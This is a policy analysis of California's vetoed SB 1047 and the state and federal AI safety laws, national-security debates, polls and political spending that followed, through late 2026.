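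Injured people can also sue over defective products, in some cases without proving carelessness. Andreessen Horowitz noted that this liability applies only once a company has sold or distributed the product, while SB 1047's duties began before training. It is unsettled whether a court would treat an AI model as a product, since many developers sell access to it as a service.

Wiener was therefore right that developers already faced liability, but the bill would also have let the state enforce it before any harm occurred. Ari Kagan, a consultant who worked with Wiener, told a public meeting that the attorney general had little capacity and would pursue only "extraordinarily important cases," according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). This should have reassured companies that feared constant lawsuits, but it also suggests that minor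 violations would have gone unpunished.

Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, was not reassured. He asked how a developer with no case law to go on could know that its view of a future risk would match that of "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years." He was objecting to the perjury clause, which legislators later removed, but the "reasonable care" standard would have left some of the same uncertainty.

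**Modified open-weight models.** If a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger spends $50,000 removing its safeguards, and someone uses the result in an attack, there are two defensible views of who is legally responsible under existing law. One is that the developer is not responsible because the stranger's changes and the attacker's crime intervened, much as a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone altered its product in a way it could not have expected. The other is that the developer is responsible because it was careless to publish the weights, knowing that people remove safeguards and that it could not recall the copies.

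Which view prevails depends mostly on what the developer could have foreseen. SB 1047 would have made the first view harder to argue by requiring developers to plan for such changes. A developer that had tested a model without its safeguards and found little danger would still have had a good defense. A developer that found serious danger would have had strong reason to keep the weights private, which was one of the bill's purposes.

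### Would companies have left, or withheld their models?

Opponents' fear that Meta would stop publishing its models made more sense for future models than for existing ones. Llama 3.1 405B fell well below the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training in mid-2025. No open-weight model on Epoch AI's list had an estimate above the threshold. But a company might have changed its plans early because it expected the law to apply eventually.

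Andreessen Horowitz's best evidence that companies would withhold products came from Europe. Like Lofgren, the firm cited Meta's decision in July 2024 to keep its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, out of the European Union. It also cited Apple's delay of AI features there. These decisions show that large companies will give up a big market, at least temporarily, when they dislike its rules.

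The Apple and Meta cases are weaker evidence about safety testing. The news report that Andreessen Horowitz cited on Apple concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta's dispute with European regulators that summer was largely about privacy law and whether the company could train models on Europeans' public posts. SB 1047 dealt with neither competition nor privacy. Meta and Apple also have their headquarters and many of their engineers in California, so withdrawing from the state would be much harder.

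The firm's examples of companies leaving California were older. Tesla and HP's corporate successor had announced moves to Texas in 2020 and 2021, and Apple had planned a large campus in North Carolina. San Francisco and San Jose also lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These moves and job losses may reflect the state's taxes, housing and regulation in general, but AI companies were not leaving. In 2023 Bay Area companies raised more than $27 billion, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups, according to Bloomberg Law.

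Leading California developers kept releasing models after SB 53, the transparency law Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI lists four from OpenAI and Anthropic that were each the most capable yet when released: GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 Pro in March, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. This is strong evidence that the law did not stop frontier releases, though it could have briefly delayed any of them.

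The evidence on investment is less clear. OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 was roughly triple its computing budget for 2025, so SB 53 did not make the company cut back. But a California company can spend its money in other states. Developers had already put their largest data centers elsewhere, including xAI's in Memphis and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, so a new one outside California is weak evidence of the law's effect. A better test would compare where AI startups form, hire and raise money before and after the law, in California and in states without one.

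Even a good result on that test would only partly answer the question about SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor." SB 53 does not require outside audits, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that it leaves out the cloud companies and auditors that SB 1047 would have regulated. Violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. SB 1047 would have allowed more than $10 million for a first violation that caused harm, even for the cheapest covered model.

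The companies' conduct in 2026 shows that they can publish safety plans and report incidents without leaving California or halting releases. But Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, so that conduct doesn't show whether Meta or any other developer would have published the weights of a covered model while facing possible penalties for changes made by others.

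## Would US rules have helped China, and should states or Congress decide?

Opponents of SB 1047 feared that it could make the United States lose its lead over China and drive some companies out of California. Supporters replied that a powerful model nobody had secured or tested was itself a danger to the country.

### Two arguments about national security

In 2023, senators cited China as a reason not to pause AI development, and a year later investors cited it against SB 1047, a much milder bill. In the June 2024 interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves" because US adversaries were not slowing down. He exaggerated what the bill's June text required, saying that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be misused.

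In its letter of August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. The firm also listed China among the places that might attract developers from California, though such moves were unlikely while US export controls kept the best AI chips out of China. OpenAI argued more mildly in a letter that month that federal rules would help preserve the American advantage. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thought the United States was ahead but called its lead "by no means guaranteed."

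Wiener answered in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that testing for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security." He attached endorsements from two former defense officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the bill continued the work of Biden's executive order. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, warned that if an adversary stole a powerful system from a leading laboratory, it "would impose considerable risks on us all," according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*.

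Weber's argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who worries about China. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost more than $100 million, without needing the chips to train it. SB 1047 would have required protection against such theft before training began, and Wang and colleagues later found little public evidence that companies had good defenses. Still, a legal duty does not guarantee that a company can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Wiener's "only" was also too strong, because delaying a model weakens security somewhat if the country's own cyber defenders could be using it.

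The opponents' argument depends on the American lead being small, on tests causing substantial delays, and on Chinese developers escaping similar limits.

### The size of the American lead

The American lead in test scores has become small. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put Chinese models 6 percent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached the top of a global ranking for programming tasks that models carry out on their own. By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily.

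Such percentages are hard to convert into months, and they can make a lead look smaller than it is. If the best American model scores 96 percent on a test and the best Chinese model scores 93 percent, the scores differ by about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes 75 percent more mistakes. The comparisons also cover only released models.

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site's computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2,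 SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, the Chinese site would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

China is mainly short of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Electricity is less of a problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States, including data centers that do no AI work.

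However, comparing these two sites overstates the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated their remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026, about 12 times the Inner Mongolia site, and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smugglers also bring chips into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that they had moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

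Chinese developers also learn from American models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

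If the American official was right, holding back a model for testing would also hold back the rivals who learn from its answers, which complicates the race argument. But SB 1047 would not have stopped distillation, which requires only ordinary customer access to a model. The bill's security duties were aimed at theft of the weights.

The gap in test scores narrowed even though Newsom had vetoed the bill, so the veto did not preserve a comfortable lead. The bill could still have done harm, since the gap might have narrowed faster if it had become law.

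### How much delay testing would have caused

The time a company needs to run safety tests is separate from the additional time it needs to fix a model that fails them. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a month later than it had planned to release the earlier model. OpenAI presumably spent most of that delay building a better model, which is what supporters of testing want a company to do. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases in general.

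For a model that passes, a delay of about a month is a reasonable guess, because the Trump administration's voluntary framework provides for up to 30 days of government access before release. If the company trains its next model during testing, the delays don't add up. Every release comes a month late, and a six-month lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If the company has to wait for the results before starting the next model, it loses another month each time.

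SB 1047 would have let companies keep training during this period, but not use an untested model to write the software for its successor. This restriction would have burdened companies more as they came to rely on their own models for research.

A month is small compared with the difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 14-fold gap between Colossus 2 and the Inner Mongolia site is equivalent to

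ln(14) ÷ ln(4.4) ≈ 1.8 years of growth

This comparison is rough because companies don't devote a whole data center to one training run, and the largest known runs have hardly grown since early 2025. It suggests that export controls, which are a federal matter, affect the race more than a month of testing would.

A small US lead also strengthens the case for the bill's security rules, because a single theft could erase a lead of only a few months. Opponents who believe the lead is that small therefore have more reason to want strict rules.

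### Limits on Chinese developers

China also regulates AI, though mostly for different purposes. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. They deal largely with content and exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, whereas SB 1047 would have applied even to models used only inside a company.

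In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would restrict the use of some of its models overseas. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already released as open source and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports.

The two governments have also begun to talk about shared limits, but these talks have not obliged Chinese companies to test models for dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 the governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should stay "always under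 human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

The opponents were mostly right that Chinese developers would not face the same rules. Wiener pointed out that SB 1047 covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. In principle that included Chinese companies, but a state attorney general would have struggled to enforce a judgment against a laboratory in Beijing.

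Strict safeguards on an American model will prevent less harm if an attacker can get similar help from a Chinese open-weight model. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as recent examples of strong Chinese open-weight releases. Lofgren and Eshoo warned in 2024 that Californians could download models published in other states, and they can also download models published in China.

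This is now a better objection to SB 1047 than the fear of delay. The bill would still have some value, because American companies still build the most capable models, and testing those gives the government some warning of what freely available models may be able to do months later. But the objection does show the value of an international agreement, which no US state can negotiate.

### One national rule, or state laws in the meantime

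OpenAI (2024) also argued for federal control by comparing AI with the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. The comparison is loose, because state commissions have long regulated local telephone service and California passed its own laws on online privacy and net neutrality. Wiener cited the privacy law as an example, saying that if California had waited for Congress, its residents would have had no protection for their data.

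The argument against a patchwork of state laws is better. Fifty laws could each require separate paperwork and might contradict one another. State regulation could also let one large state set policy for the whole country, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California. That influence was an advantage for Wiener, who wanted the whole industry to test its models, but voters in other states had not elected him.

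Both sides said in 2024 that federal law would be best. They disagreed about whether Congress would pass one, and opponents pointed to several signs that it was about to act:

- **OpenAI** told Wiener that members of Congress had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models." But of its three examples, one would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have given researchers access to computing power, and the third would have paid for education. None would have regulated a developer, and all three died when that Congress ended in January 2025.
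- **Nancy Pelosi** pointed to a bipartisan House task force under Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in an August 2024 statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The task force published its report that December, but it had no power to make law.
- **Zoe Lofgren** said on the day of the veto that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance," according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Less than four months later, Trump revoked Biden's order.

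Supporters of regulation could be too hopeful as well. In October 2024, ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, jointly urged Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute, telling members that they were "positioned to act this year" (ITI and ARI, 2024). Committees in both chambers had approved bipartisan bills to do so. Congress passed neither, although the bills placed no duty on developers and had support from both industry and its critics.

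Congress did act on one of the present harms Lofgren had listed. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But as Wiener had predicted, Congress had not required safety tests for frontier models by December 2026. This supports his decision not to wait for Congress but doesn't show that SB 1047 was the right law.

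### The state laws that followed

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The state Senate first passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed it a year after his veto. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
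|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Testing | Required before use or release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | The company publishes its approach to testing and must follow it | The company describes its methods in detail and must carry them out |
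| Publication | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Liability | The state could seek damages for harm | None for what others do with a model | No new right for injured people to sue |
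| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither of the newer laws sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. A developer could comply with both by reporting a serious risk honestly and following its own weak plan. The bill New York's legislature originally passed banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to both provisions before signing the act. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version, although OpenAI had wanted in 2024 to leave frontier models to the federal government.

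New York is going further than the final text of SB 1047 in one respect, by creating a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance. California's legislators had removed a similar body, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill in August 2024.

Illinois has restored another part of SB 1047, the requirement for annual independent audits. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047. The Paypers describes the law as otherwise similar to those of California and New York.

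SB 53 defines the disasters it covers more precisely than SB 1047 did. Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes its definition as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined and set its damage threshold at $500 million.

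SB 1047 covered cyberattacks in which a model gave a hacker precise instructions for attacking infrastructure. SB 53's newer definition counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with little human supervision, so it may not cover an attack in which a skilled criminal directs each step.

The revenue threshold also leaves out some companies. A new company that earned $200 million but spent $500 million training a frontier model would have owed the full set of duties under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it has to publish only basic information about the model. A revenue threshold protects startups better than a cost threshold does, but it can exempt models that are as risky as the ones it covers.

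Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security program at UC Berkeley, expected SB 53 to produce public information that would help reveal threats in time, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The law is better suited to that aim than to the more ambitious one of preventing a dangerous release.

The patchwork of state laws is manageable so far. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a developer can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to coordinate its rules with others and said it intended to sign a European code of practice with requirements similar to many that California was considering (OpenAI, 2025). By then the company objected mainly to duplication, which legislators can reduce by accepting the same documents. But each new state may add a requirement, as Illinois did with audits.

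### Attempts to override state laws

California has applied the argument for uniform rules to its own cities. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the California Legislature. Republicans in Washington wanted to override state rules in a similar way.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years without creating federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, so nearly every Republican senator voted against it. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

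Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. In January, the department set up a task force for the lawsuits. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration must persuade a court that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

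Opponents of SB 1047 had asked for federal rules instead of state ones. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without creating federal ones, so someone could consistently oppose both SB 1047 and the moratorium.

### The federal bills of December 2026

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

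- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, the discussion draft that would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

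All three go further than SB 1047 in at least one way, because under that bill California's attorney general would have had to ask a court to stop a release. As OpenAI wanted in 2024, they would also give the job to federal officials, who have better access to classified knowledge about weapons.

None of these federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can set a single standard that replaces theirs. These proposals take the first approach, so companies would not get the uniform rules they have asked for. The public would benefit by keeping state protections if a later administration enforced the federal law weakly. A compromise might replace state rules only where the federal ones are at least as strict, but legislators would have to agree on how to compare them.

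The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these proposals that has not become law by then will have to start again.

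## What the polls and political spending show

While SB 1047 was before California's legislature, supporters and opponents both paid for polls, and each side reported that voters agreed with it. In May 2024 one of the bill's sponsors found 77 percent support. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent. Most of that gap probably came from differences in the polls' questions.

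### How the wording changed the answers

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the May poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action paid YouGov for a national poll in September, the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The Chamber's pollster published its results in a memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

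The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, polled Californians several times, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics complained about such polls, AIPI's director and Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher skeptical of regulating AI, wrote new questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Pollster and sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
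|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Only the safety purpose | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), for the California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Opponents only | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Only the safety purpose | 78% | 12% |
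| AIPI, with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

Before mentioning the bill, the Chamber's pollster told respondents that AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years, a very large increase for a state with about 18 million jobs. He then described a new agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed" and "small startup companies" facing fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats." He also warned that "burdensome regulations" might drive companies away. The question included nothing about safety tests or any danger the bill was meant to prevent.

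Some of this had a basis in the July text, which still included the Frontier Model Division. But only a company that had spent a great deal on training a model could face a fine of that size, not a small startup. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring."

The sponsors' questions favored the bill. They described it as requiring developers of the "most powerful AI systems" to test for "catastrophic harm," such as a power grid failure or a biological weapon, and to add "reasonable safeguards" if they found a danger. Few people object to reasonable safeguards against catastrophe, and the questions did not mention costs, open-weight models or the possibility that companies would leave. In May the description was also milder than the bill, which then required "reasonable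 assurance" and would have created a new state division. By September the description fit the amended bill fairly well.

YouGov used almost the same description of the bill as David Binder Research and got almost the same result, although its survey was national and took place four months later, after major amendments. Respondents were evidently reacting to the description they had just read, since few can have known the bill itself.

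The clearest comparison comes from early August, before those amendments. On August 4 and 5, according to AIPI's *Poll*, the institute surveyed 1,000 California voters, and it found 65 percent support. The Chamber's pollster began four days later and found 28 percent. AIPI had given a margin of error of 5.2 points for a sample of that size in July, and the Chamber's was 3.1, so sampling error could explain a difference of roughly

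√(5.2² + 3.1²) ≈ 6 points

The actual difference was 37 points. Different panels of respondents may explain a little of the rest, but not much. To measure the effect of wording exactly, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different question.

The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the best guide to what Californians thought after hearing the arguments for and against the bill. It found 62 percent support, including 53 percent among Republicans. That is 15 points below the sponsors' first figure but still a clear majority. When the pollsters listed prominent people on each side, only 48 percent sided with supporters, who included Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and 33 percent sided with opponents such as Pelosi. That question also measured how popular those people were.

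Answer options also affect poll results. YouGov's first question let people say they were not sure, and 10 percent did. Its second question, on whether Newsom should sign the bill, offered only yes or no. Support rose two points to 80 percent and opposition rose eight points to 20 percent, so most of the undecided apparently leaned toward a veto when they had to choose. The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, put the higher support figure in the title of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

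Both sides also asked voters whether California or Washington should act. The Chamber's pollster found that voters preferred federal policies to state ones by 51 to 25 percent. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. These results are compatible, because a person can prefer a national law and still want the state to act in the meantime, as Wiener did.

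### Agreement and priority

In David Binder Research's May poll, 86 percent of voters said AI safety rules were an important priority for California, and 61 percent called them very important. But the published question did not ask voters to rank AI against housing, crime or the cost of living, and people tend to call most issues important when asked about each one alone.

In July, AIPI asked Californians a more revealing question, which was how their state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. Thirty-eight percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. These figures probably overstate the bill's electoral importance, because respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about it. AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient to voters than other topics.

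Opinions on the details were also weakly held. In the same poll, 74 percent supported safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53 percent supported the Frontier Model Division, and 34 percent were unsure about it. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, nevertheless claimed in August that there was an "undeniable public mandate" for the version without Anthropic's changes, which kept the division. The public did want AI companies to take precautions, but probably few voters had a settled view on which state office should check them.

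This helps explain how Newsom could veto a bill that most voters seemed to like. The companies and investors who opposed it cared a great deal and had the means to make their case to him. Far more people in the general public supported it, but few of them were likely to punish him for a veto.

By November 2026, AI was influencing how people voted, though mainly for reasons other than safety testing. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These results don't measure support for safety testing, because someone who votes against a data center may be worried about electricity bills, noise or jobs.

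### Lobbyists and donors in 2024

Several opponents of SB 1047 focused their lobbying on Governor Gavin Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant Newsom had attended in violation of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator formally lobbied in California for the first time and also chose a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, The American Prospect reported. Hiring such lobbyists gets a company heard, but it does not show whether Newsom would have signed the bill without them, particularly since he could have come to his doubts about it on his own.

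The magazine also examined contributions to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, the three Silicon Valley Democrats who led the congressional opposition. Counting only each member's 20 largest career contributors, it found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors. Another $1.5 million came from software companies whose industry groups opposed the bill. Together these made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top contributors. Google was the largest source, at almost $1 million.

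These sums are large, but they cover whole careers, and Lofgren and Eshoo had each been in Congress for about three decades. Most of the money was therefore probably unrelated to SB 1047. The totals also include donations from employees, many of whom live in or near the three districts.

Pelosi's household had a more direct financial interest. Her disclosure for 2023 listed holdings in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia worth between $16 million and $80 million. Still, the cost of testing a few models would hardly have affected the value of companies that large.

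The bill's supporters also had wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had made grants to the Center for AI Safety. A foundation has no AI product to protect, but its money can still determine which arguments lawmakers hear most often. Economic Security Project Action accused the technology companies of a "multi-million dollar campaign" of false information without detailing the spending.

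### The super PACs

The dispute moved into congressional elections in August 2025, when Leading the Future started with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It favors light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

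A rival network, Public First, followed within months to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used on elections. That condition has limited effect, because a nonprofit that receives money for its other work can ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

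Brad Carson, the former Oklahoma congressman who leads Public First, rejected the idea that the group was Anthropic's tool. He told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nonprofit groups before Anthropic contributed $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. More than two-fifths of that, $21.3 million by Sledge's count, went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan.

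Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, although Sledge's total suggests the figure was closer to $13 million. Bores presented the race as a choice between regulating the powerful and leaving them alone. One of his opponents, Jack Schlossberg, called it a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

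Bores came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Six days before the vote, Carson had said of the two men, "We win either way." Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a success, but industry opponents of regulation had spent $8.1 million on a race whose winner agreed with Bores on much of what they had objected to.

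After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

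Wiener's winning campaign for Pelosi's seat had at least $18 million in spending behind it, against $5 million for Connie Chan, according to Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*. As the title suggests, he also had the advantages of experience and a head start. His victory shows that writing SB 1047 did not end his career, but it is not evidence that San Francisco's voters chose him because of the bill.

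### What the spending can show about influence

A group can make itself look powerful by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network and a model for the AI groups. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 percent. White found that the AI groups also won the safe races, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

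The money may have had an effect even though Bores lost. He might have finished further behind without Public First's help, or won if neither network had spent anything. He thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If so, the campaign against him may have helped his cause even if it made him less likely to win.

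Attack spending could have its most important effect on politicians it never targets. A legislator might quietly drop a bill for fear of such spending, and campaign filings would not show it. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores because, he said, OpenAI had threatened "to make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation.

There is some evidence that the spending was not a strong deterrent. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future began, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the month after Bores lost. But New York's law was weaker than Bores's original proposal, and Leading the Future accepted it only in that weaker form. The group also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog claims violates federal disclosure rules.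 Outsiders can see that a network spent money routed this way, but they may not learn who was finally paid or for what.
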